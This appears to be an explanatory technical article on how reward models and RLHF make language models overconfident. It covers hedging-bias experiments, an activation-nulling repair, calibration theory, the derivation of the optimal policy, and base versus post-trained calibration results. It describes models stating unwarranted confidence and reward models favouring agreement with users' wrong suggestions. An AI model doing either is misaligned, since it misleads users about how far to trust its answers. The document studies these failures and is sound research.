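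User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tests new models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they use the product. This test measured quick approval, which the model had been partly trained to earn. Some of the company's own testers had said that the new model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because the results from users were favourable, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

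## How reward models score stated confidence

In RLHF, raters' choices affect the language model only through a reward model, which learns from those choices how to score answers. If raters often chose confident answers, the reward model may score confident wording higher, even in answers that no rater has compared. Researchers test for this by giving a reward model the same answer worded at two levels of confidence and checking which version scores higher.

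### What the labels leave out

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Both are wrong, since the capital is Canberra, but every rater has to pick one, and 73 pick Sydney. The reward model then learns to score Sydney about 1 higher. It would have learned the same gap if the pair had been "Canberra" and "Sydney" and 73 raters had picked Canberra. The labels record which answer each rater preferred, but not whether that answer was correct.

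A rejected answer can also be right. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that in one public set of mathematics comparisons, chosen and rejected solutions with similar ratings often reached the same answer by different reasoning.

Bradley-Terry can represent a tie by giving two answers equal scores, which means each is expected to win half the time. An even split among many raters would produce this result, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it lists the lack of ties as a limitation because the model forces a strict preference. But with a single rater per pair, the record always has a winner, even if the rater thought both answers were useless.

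Because the scores have no fixed zero, a reward model could also add a different constant to its scores on each prompt and fit the data equally well. Rafailov and colleagues show that such shifts don't change the optimal policy either. A score of 2 therefore needn't mean the same chance of being right on the Australia question as on an arithmetic problem. One network scores every prompt, so its scores may be roughly comparable, but the loss doesn't require this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step for turning reward scores into probabilities.

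A low score is not a penalty in itself during training, because its effect depends on how other answers to the same prompt score. If every answer the policy is likely to give is wrong, training still pushes it towards whichever wrong answer scores highest. "I don't know" becomes more likely only if it scores above those wrong answers.

A reward model could still learn to score confidence well. Raters could judge whether "It's definitely Sydney" should score below "It might be Sydney", since both answer the same prompt. The training data would need pairs of responses that give the same answer with different confidence. Leng and colleagues say that reward-model training sets generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so a reward model has to generalise from other things it has learned when it scores a response containing "Confidence: 9".

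### The same answer with a different number

Leng and colleagues tested how reward models respond to stated confidence using RewardBench, a public benchmark of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer. Before each prompt, they added an instruction asking for a reply followed by a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then appended a random score to the existing answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They compared the answers in four ways.

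| Mode | Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen against rejected, with no added instruction or scores | Chosen usually scored higher |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen with low confidence against rejected with high | Rejected won far more often than before |
| Chosen with confidence | The same chosen answer with high and low confidence | High confidence consistently scored higher |
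| Rejected with confidence | The same rejected answer with high and low confidence | High confidence consistently scored higher |

In the last two modes, the text is identical apart from the stated confidence, so answer quality can't explain the difference in reward. Rewarding high confidence may be appropriate when raters chose the answer, but the reward models also rewarded it when raters had rejected the answer.

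The main tests covered ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a conventional reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a language model trained with DPO whose own probabilities supply the reward. Both showed the bias, so it isn't limited to models with a separate scoring layer.

Leng and colleagues then tested more reward models, with and without the added instruction. All of them favoured high confidence to varying degrees, but less strongly without the instruction. This may be because the instruction asks for confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness", which makes a high number a claim that the answer is good. Without the instruction, the meaning of a number at the end of a reply is less obvious.

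The test uses RewardBench, which limits what it can show about truth. In one example, a user asks how to detail a car, and the rejected answer gives ordinary advice about washing, polishing and vacuuming. It is hard to say how much confidence that answer deserves. The experiment shows that reward models score answers higher for stating confidence, whether or not the benchmark prefers those answers. Testing whether they also do this regardless of truth requires questions with known answers.

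### Hedged and direct answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran that kind of test on five reward models. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which applies one training procedure to different language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The Llama version led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth model, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also builds on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a smaller network.

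The questions came from four sets:

- GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of school mathematics problems
- MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects
- PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions from which the researchers took the three most plausible wrong answers
- BIG-bench, from which they used 18 varied multiple-choice tasks.

Each answer appeared either directly, as "The answer is" followed by the answer, or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Fein and colleagues argue that an unbiased reward model that is capable of the task should rank the four possible versions like this:

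$$r(\text{right}) \;\ge\; r(\text{right, hedged}) \;\ge\; r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \;\ge\; r(\text{wrong})$$

All five models tended to reverse the last step, scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. The first two columns of figures below are simple averages over the four question sets. The last column shows how much less often a model picked the right answer over a wrong one when only the right answer was hedged.

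| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged right beats direct wrong | Loss of accuracy from the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

Accuracy falls by 22.6 points on average. DeBERTa loses the least, but its accuracy without the penalty is only about 50%, which is chance level. On the mathematics questions, all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged right one more than half the time. In the one exception to the general pattern, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA.

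The same calculation gives the three 8-billion-parameter models an accuracy of roughly 75% when both answers were direct, so their preference for firm wording wasn't due to a complete inability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But this ability had little effect on how they scored hedged answers. On MMLU, the Skywork Llama model preferred the direct version of a right answer to the hedged version 99.7% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong.

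The direct answers in this test don't include phrases such as "I'm certain", but readers treat plain statements much like expressions of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's replies to trivia questions. People were willing to rely on the reply about nine times in ten when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it was a plain statement. When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about nine times in ten. A reward model that favours plain wrong answers therefore favours wording that makes people less likely to check them.

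A little algebra shows what these preferences would do to a policy that is unsure of its answer. Let a be the score that a hedge costs a right answer, and b the score that it gains a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, hedging raises the expected score when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If a and b are both 1, hedging raises the expected score when the answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If a is 1 and b is 3, the threshold is 75%. The ranking that Fein and colleagues propose requires only that a and b are not negative, so a reward model could satisfy it and still reward hedging at the wrong times. But if hedging also lowers the score of wrong answers, b is negative, and hedging lowers the expected score however unlikely the answer is to be right. The table suggests that b is usually negative for all five models,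 though it reports how often each version scores higher rather than the size of the gap.

Fein and colleagues also tried adding the labels "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the right answer first, and which label got the highest score when added to that answer. The correlation between the two was 0.35 for the Skywork Llama model, 0.27 for AllenAI, 0.18 and 0.07 for the larger and smaller Qwen models, and zero for DeBERTa. In some reward models, then, the scores for stated confidence are related to correctness, but weakly.

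### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward model. Their method relies on the model's activations, the list of numbers that the network computes for an answer before its output layer turns them into a score. A feature such as hedging may correspond to a particular direction in the space of these numbers. The repair has four steps:

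1. Take 500 to about 1,200 questions from each set, kept apart from the test questions, and write answers in both hedged and direct form.
2. Run both forms through the reward model and record the final-layer activations at the last token.
3. Average the activations of the hedged answers, subtract the average for the direct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the hedging direction, **p**.
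4. For any new answer, remove the part of its activations **h** that lies along **p**, and let the output layer score the rest.

The last step uses this formula:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The number α sets how much of the component along the hedging direction to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. Suppose a reward model has only two activations, and its output layer subtracts the first from the second. A hedged answer has activations (3, 4) and scores 1, while the direct version has (1, 4) and scores 3. If the hedging direction is (1, 0), the repair with α = 1 changes both to (0, 4), and both score 4. In a real network the two versions also differ in other directions, so their scores can still differ, but the difference no longer comes from the average effect of a hedge.

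The repair nearly eliminated the accuracy penalty, which ended between −3.6 and 1.8 points for the five models. Averaged over the four sets, hedged wrong answers now scored higher than direct wrong ones 46% of the time for DeBERTa and 60% to 70% of the time for the four newer models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by about 2 points for DeBERTa and changed by less than a point for the newer models.

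The remaining preferences depended more on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, the Skywork Llama model now chose the direct version of a right answer 65% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 34% on questions it got wrong. Fein and colleagues report this reversal for every model, but it doesn't hold on every question set. On the mathematics questions, the larger Qwen model still preferred direct answers 61% of the time when it was wrong.

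On more varied prompts, the effect was modest. The researchers collected 257 cases in which the repair changed a model's preferred answer on RewardBench 2, and had GPT-5.1 rate from 1 to 10 how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The average rose from 2.4 for the answers preferred before the repair to 3.3 for those preferred after it.

The explicit labels were harder to fix, because removing their directions could also remove useful information. With α at 1, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness roughly doubled for the larger Qwen model, to 0.39, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. Halving α prevented that drop but did not measurably improve the Llama model. With α at 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for every model. Anyone using the method would need questions with known answers to choose α.

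The same technique also reduced biases towards answers of a certain length or in a certain position, but it failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues found that, on questions the reward models got right without a suggestion, the models favoured agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing an "agreement" direction from the larger Qwen model cut this on BIG-bench from 37% to 16%. But on questions the model otherwise got wrong, correct suggestions now helped only 17% of the time, down from 57%. The same direction covered agreement with both correct and wrong suggestions.

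Fein and colleagues also class a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant, but their evidence for this is weaker because, after they removed one direction, a simple classifier could barely detect style in the activations of four of the five reward models. The result for hedging was similar.

### Labels, length or the underlying model

Length is the easiest explanation to check, because a hedge adds words and some reward models score long answers lower. Leng and colleagues' test largely rules it out for numerical scores, since "Confidence: 9" is as long as "Confidence: 2". DeBERTa penalised hedging even though it strongly favoured longer answers in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. The four newer models did penalise length, and their accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points when the right answer grew from about 170 words to about 480. But a seven-word hedge lowered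 their accuracy by 23 to 31 points, too much for length alone to explain.

The evidence that human labels favor confidence is more direct. Zhou and colleagues examined base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and preference datasets to find where overconfident language comes from. They identify training on human feedback as a key contributor and report that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Annotators could also have preferred confident answers because the hedged answers in those datasets were worse. But Hosking and colleagues used instructions to vary the tone of answers, and their results suggest that raters judge firm answers more leniently.

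Leng and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on examples that paired high confidence with chosen answers and low confidence with rejected ones. The models then scored rejected answers higher when they stated low confidence than when they stated high confidence. Suitable comparisons can therefore correct the bias towards high confidence, but this result doesn't show that unsuitable comparisons caused it.

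The underlying language model seems to affect the size of the bias more than its direction. The three Skywork models share a training procedure, and all three lose 23 to 31 points from a hedge. They differ much more in how well their preferred confidence label matches correctness, with the smallest model near zero. Model size and family both vary among the three, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

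Pretraining text is not an obvious source of the bias either. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found that on question-answering websites in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. Language models were also 7% less accurate when the prompt expressed high certainty than when it expressed low certainty. The study did not test reward models, but if reward models kept these associations from pretraining, one would expect them to score hedged answers higher than they do.

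The labels are therefore the most likely main source of the penalty on hedges. Their role is less clear for numerical confidence scores, which the training data rarely contain. A reward model may extend what it has learned about hedges to numbers, or it may treat a high number like any other favourable description of an answer. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to train reward models from the same language model, some on data with the penalty on hedges and some on data without it, and then test both kinds on numbers.

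## Why maximising a learned reward removes the pressure towards calibration

A reward model that favours firm wording can make a language model sound too sure, but correcting the reward model would not be enough to keep the language model's confidence accurate. Even if every right answer earned a point and every wrong one earned nothing, training for the highest score could push the language model's confidence far above its accuracy. Pretraining and SFT use a different objective, which penalises excess confidence.

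### Two objectives on the same questions

Pretraining and SFT minimise cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text in its training data. Take a set of questions with two possible answers each. The model's favourite answer is right 60% of the time, and nothing in a question reveals whether it is one of the 60%. If the model gives its favourite a probability p, the average loss is

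$$L(p) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at p = 0.6. A model that assigns 95% to its top answer can lower its loss by moving probability to the other answer, and training pushes it to do so.

Suppose the model instead earns 1 point for each right answer. Its average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1.

| Probability of the favourite | Average cross-entropy loss | Average reward |
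|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 1.85 | 0.598 |

Both columns use the same true answers. The loss rises steeply as the other answer's probability approaches zero, while the reward increases linearly with the favourite's probability, all the way to certainty. Maximising the reward makes sense if the aim is to get questions right, because always giving the favourite gets 60% of them right, while giving it only 60% of the time gets 52% right. But the model's probabilities then no longer indicate how often it is right.

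### The calibration theorem

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of the cross-entropy half of this comparison. They define confidence as the share of a model's responses that give its most common answer. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on some questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could lower its loss with a simple rule that makes every phrasing of its most common answer less likely whenever its confidence is 70%.

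An adjustment of this kind multiplies the probability of each text z by the exponential of some number w(z), then rescales the results to add up to one:

$$(p \star w)(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{w(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{w(z')}}$$

In the theorem, w is zero for texts that don't give the leading answer, and for texts that do, it depends only on the model's confidence. Such an adjustment can lower the model's confidence in all its 70% answers and raise it in all its 40% ones, but it can't treat two questions at 70% differently. The theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its cross-entropy loss on them.

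The proof considers how a very small adjustment w changes the loss. At each confidence level, the slope of the loss is the gap between confidence and accuracy. If confidence is too high, a negative w reduces the loss, and if it is too low, a positive w does. The slope is zero in every direction only if confidence equals accuracy at every level. The loss is also convex in w, so if no small adjustment reduces it, no large one does either. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly calibrated models are those whose loss such adjustments can reduce only slightly.

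The theorem doesn't show that training produces such a model. Showing this requires two more steps, which Nakkiran and colleagues present as conjectures with partial support.

One assumption is that a pretrained model has already made any improvement that was easy to learn. An earlier theorem partly supports this by showing that training a slightly larger network removes the improvements that a smaller network could represent. The other assumption is that a model can easily learn to adjust the probabilities of its answers if it can predict, before it starts writing, how those answers will divide among the possible meanings. A language model writes one token at a time, so making "Paris" less likely as an answer may require changing the probabilities for the first word of the sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from running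 estimates of how likely the finished response is to have each meaning. This shows that a network could easily represent the adjustment, but not that training would find it.

The second conjecture also gives no reason to expect calibration, even from a base model, when the model works through a hard mathematics problem step by step, because it usually can't predict its final answer in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only when the test questions resemble the training data, so they would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

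Cross-entropy also has to be low on text outside the training set. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that people often keep training image classifiers after the test loss has started to rise, because the error rate is still falling, and some of those classifiers are badly overconfident. Developers of language models watch the test loss closely and stop earlier.

The theory applies to SFT because SFT uses the same loss on example answers. It doesn't apply to RLHF, because reducing an answer's excess probability lowers the cross-entropy but doesn't necessarily raise the reward. The same is true of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, as the last column of the table illustrates. Nakkiran and colleagues say they have no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, though their theory doesn't rule it out. The theory covers only confidence measured from the model's own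 probabilities, such as agreement among samples, so it doesn't cover stated confidence at any stage of training.

### The policy that maximises the reward

The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy from moving all the way to certainty, and a short derivation shows where it stops instead. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the steps for a result that they credit to Rafailov and colleagues. Dividing the objective by β and writing the reward as the logarithm of an exponential gives, for each prompt,

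$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The product inside the first logarithm doesn't add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

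The objective then equals −𝔻_KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z(x). The policy can't change Z(x), and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is the one that makes the divergence zero, which is π* itself. It is the starting distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled. For any two answers Z(x) cancels, leaving

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

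The model in the earlier example gives its favourite answer 60% and is right 60% of the time, so the odds on the favourite are 1.5 to 1. If the reward model scores the favourite 0.5 higher than the alternative, whether or not the favourite is right, and β is 0.1, training multiplies these odds by e⁵, or about 148, which makes them 223 to 1. The model now gives its favourite a probability of 99.6%, but the favourite is still right 60% of the time.

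A score advantage of 0.5 is small. Under Bradley-Terry, it means that 62% of raters prefer that answer. The result depends heavily on the penalty weight:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.6% |

A 62–38 split among raters gives odds of about 1.65 to 1, and training multiplies the policy's odds by that figure raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, training on one such split has the same effect as ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength.

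The formula for π* is also the adjustment in the calibration theorem, with w equal to r/β. The theorem therefore implies that giving every favourite the same bonus can't lower a calibrated model's cross-entropy. In the example, the loss rises from 0.67 to 2.17. Pretraining would push the model strongly back to 60%, but under the RLHF objective it is already at the optimum.

DPO leads to the same policy, although its loss is a form of cross-entropy that measures how well the policy predicts raters' picks. The loss calibrates β times the change in the policy's log-odds between two answers, so if β is 0.1, the log-odds have to move by ten times the log-odds of the raters' split. If the data contain only one rating for a pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling however far apart the probabilities of the two answers get.

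Real training may stop well short of this optimum. The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers, which a network shared across all prompts can do only approximately.

Sharpening doesn't always make confidence less useful for finding errors. If every favourite has the same score advantage of 0.5, answers at 60% and 90% move to 99.6% and 99.9%. ECE rises, but AUROC doesn't change because the answers stay in the same order. Discrimination gets worse when score advantages vary for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, if the 90% answer has an advantage of only 0.1, perhaps because it reads less well, it moves to 96%, below the answer that began at 60%.

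### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for when a policy almost entirely disregards a minority preference. They are mainly concerned with matters of opinion, which a later section covers. Without a penalty, if 51% of people prefer one answer, the optimal policy gives it every time. With β at 0.1, they calculate that a preference above 70% in the reward model can become one above 99% in the policy.

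They also identify a cause of bias that remains when β is 1. The policy's odds are then the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, so they match the raters' odds only if the reference model was evenly split. If the reference model favours one answer by 99 to 1 and raters are undecided, the policy stays at 99 to 1. A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this, and neither would replacing the KL divergence with a related measure. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

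In tests on Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, because longer responses have lower probabilities. This result is therefore a poor guide to factual confidence, since a short and a long version of the same answer can have very different probabilities.

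In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained to put nearly all its probability on the winner of each pair does the same on multiple-choice factual questions, favouring one letter whether or not it is correct. This collapse could explain overconfidence on such questions, but so could sharpening by a reward model that scores some answers higher than others.

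### Matching the raters' split

To prevent collapse, the 2024 paper replaces the KL penalty with the term −log π(y|x). Averaged over the policy's answers, this is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The same derivation, without the reference model and with β equal to 1, gives a policy proportional to exp(r). For two answers, its probabilities are the Bradley-Terry probabilities. If 62% of raters prefer one answer, the policy gives that answer 62% of the time.

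Xiao and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only term that works among those that depend only on the prompt and the policy's probability for an answer. They require the matching policy to be optimal, which gives a differential equation with solutions −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The two constants don't affect which policy is best. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the global optimum. It also uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers. The policy matches the reward model, so it matches people's preferences only if the reward model does.

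The first attempt to train OPT-1.3B this way produced unnatural text. The model's perplexity, which is higher when its tokens are less predictable, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives some reward to a huge number of meaningless strings, which the reference model would otherwise have kept out. They therefore apply the entropy term only to responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and use the standard penalty for the rest.

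This version brought the policy closer to the reward model's preferences, reducing the divergence between them from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But in the Llama comparison, the outputs became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

Matching the raters' split doesn't make a model calibrated about facts. A score advantage of 0.5 gives the preferred answer a 62% probability on every question, which is about right if that answer has a 60% chance of being true but much too low if it has a 90% chance. In the earlier example of two wrong answers about Australia's capital, the matching policy would choose Sydney over Melbourne 73% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want the match only for prompts with no single correct answer.

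### Sharp probabilities and confident wording

The formula for the optimal policy applies to everything a model writes, including its stated confidence. Suppose that before training, a model writes "60%" after nine in ten of its answers and "95%" after the rest, and that the reward model adds 0.5 for the higher figure. With β at 0.1, the trained model writes "95%" about 94% of the time. A model can learn to state high confidence in this way even if its distribution over answers doesn't sharpen. If its samples split 60–40 between two answers to a question before training, they still do afterwards, provided that the reward model scores both answers equally and the model was no more likely to write "95%" after one than after the other.

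Conversely, if the reward model scores one answer higher than the others regardless of the stated confidence, the policy may give that answer in 99.6% of samples and still state 60% confidence in it. A user would then do better to trust the stated confidence than the agreement among samples.

The difference matters for temperature scaling, a common repair that works on a model's probabilities after training. It divides the model's logits, the raw scores z_i from which it computes probabilities, by a number T:

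$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Developers choose T by minimising cross-entropy on questions with known answers, which restores some of the pressure towards calibration that reward training removed.

If training has raised all the odds to the same power, a single temperature reverses the sharpening exactly. A constant score advantage multiplies the odds instead, and a single temperature can only partly correct this. Suppose half of a model's answers were calibrated at 60% and half at 90%, and training moved them to 99.6% and 99.9%. The best single temperature is about 5.3, and it brings them to 74% and 80%, which is much better than before but still too high for the first group and too low for the second.

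Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted to one set of questions often fails on another. One reason may be that, in the formula for π*, the amount of sharpening depends on the score gaps, which could be larger in some subjects than in others.

Temperature scaling can't reverse a tendency to state high confidence. In the example above, "95%" has become more likely than "60%", and no temperature changes the order of two probabilities. Raising the temperature only brings them closer together. If the temperature applies only to the tokens of the answer, the stated figure doesn't change.

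### What would keep a reward-trained model calibrated

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. If the reference model is calibrated, the trained model stays calibrated as long as exp(r/β) gives each answer exactly the weight the evidence warrants.

Suppose the reward model scores the right answer 0.5 higher on 75% of questions and the wrong answer 0.5 higher on the rest, regardless of how confident the language model was. A higher score should then triple the odds that an answer is right. If the language model gives its favourite answer a probability of 60% and the reward model also scores that answer higher, the odds should rise from 1.5 to 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. Training produces this result if exp(0.5/β) = 3, so β must be about 0.46. If β is 0.1, the probability rises to 99.6%. If the reward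 model scores the other answer higher, that answer should get 67%, but with β at 0.1 it gets 99%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75% with either value of β, so a developer who measured only accuracy would see no difference.

In practice, one value of β would rarely be right for every subject. A reward model might be 90% reliable on geography and 55% reliable on medicine, yet give similar score gaps in both. Xiao and colleagues note that β can correct the scale of an imperfect reward model. A very large β would also preserve the starting model's calibration, but only by preventing the model from learning much from the reward.

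Another approach is to bring cross-entropy back after preference training. Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tune preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions with known answers, and report that ECE falls from between 14% and 20% to between 2% and 7%. They define a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach while perfectly calibrated. Below it, a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. Further fine-tuning for accuracy can take a model past the threshold, so they add a second loss term that groups questions by the model's confidence and pulls the probabilities in each group towards the group's measured accuracy. A developer can't locate the threshold from their definition, and the method adjusts the probabilities of answer letters rather than stated confidence.

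Jin and colleagues instead adjust the training loss to increase entropy on questions held out from training, which doesn't require knowing the answers. Higher entropy lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and they acknowledge that it could rise too much. They therefore also minimise an adjusted cross-entropy loss on questions with known answers, which is the only part of the method that depends on which answers are true.

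A reward can also create pressure towards calibration if it scores a stated probability with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Maximising the reward may still make the model settle on a single figure, but the figure with the highest expected reward is then the true probability.

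## Measured calibration before and after post-training

If training on a learned reward removes the pressure towards calibration, a model's calibration should get worse during post-training. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same questions before and after post-training. Calibration error is higher afterwards in most of these comparisons, but many measure the effect of several training stages together. The results are also less consistent for the confidence a model states than for the probabilities it assigns to its answers.

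### Early comparisons

The best-known example is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence was close to its accuracy, but the gap was much larger after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the report a notable exception because later releases did not show how RLHF affects calibration.

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar loss of calibration in a model trained with RLHF. They reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that adjusting the temperature largely restored it. This would be expected if training had mostly sharpened the model's probabilities. But adjusting the temperature requires access to those probabilities, which many users don't have.

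In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues asked models trained with human feedback to state their confidence, and found that their stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. But Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that stated confidence tends to be too high, and a 2026 comparison of six pairs of models, described below, found large errors in stated confidence both before and after post-training.

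### Base models and their post-trained versions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with over 650 evaluations, to test their theory of why base models are calibrated. They used base and post-trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their question sets contain mathematics problems and two contain factual questions. They measured confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled answers to each question.

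Nearly all base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. The more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Base models became underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. Confidence is the share of samples that agree on an answer, so 30 of 50 gives 60%, even if answers with that much support are nearly always right. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on harder problems. Post-training therefore doesn't always lead to overconfidence, and the same pair of models can give different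 results depending on whether they reason before answering.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked whether post-training or the chat format causes the loss of calibration. Post-trained models normally receive text in a chat template, a fixed layout that labels the user's and the assistant's text. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only with this template and base models only without it, so the format could have explained the difference in calibration.

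The tests covered a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, with the probabilities of the answer letters as the measure of confidence. Each base model answered without a template, and its post-trained version answered both with and without one.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
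| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 15.8 points, of which 13.1 came from post-training and 2.7 from the template. The increase ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama model to 36 for the smaller Gemma model. Accuracy rose by about 5 points over the same steps. With the template, the smaller Gemma model got 58% of the questions right. A model with that accuracy would have an ECE of 42 points if it gave 100% confidence to every answer it chose.

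The Brier score got worse too, by 8 points on average. Neither measure alone shows whether the post-trained models became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models directly about each of the four options. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability a model assigned to "true" when asked whether an answer was correct, a percentage it stated, and its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The averages over the six pairs are as follows.

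| Confidence signal | Base ECE | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

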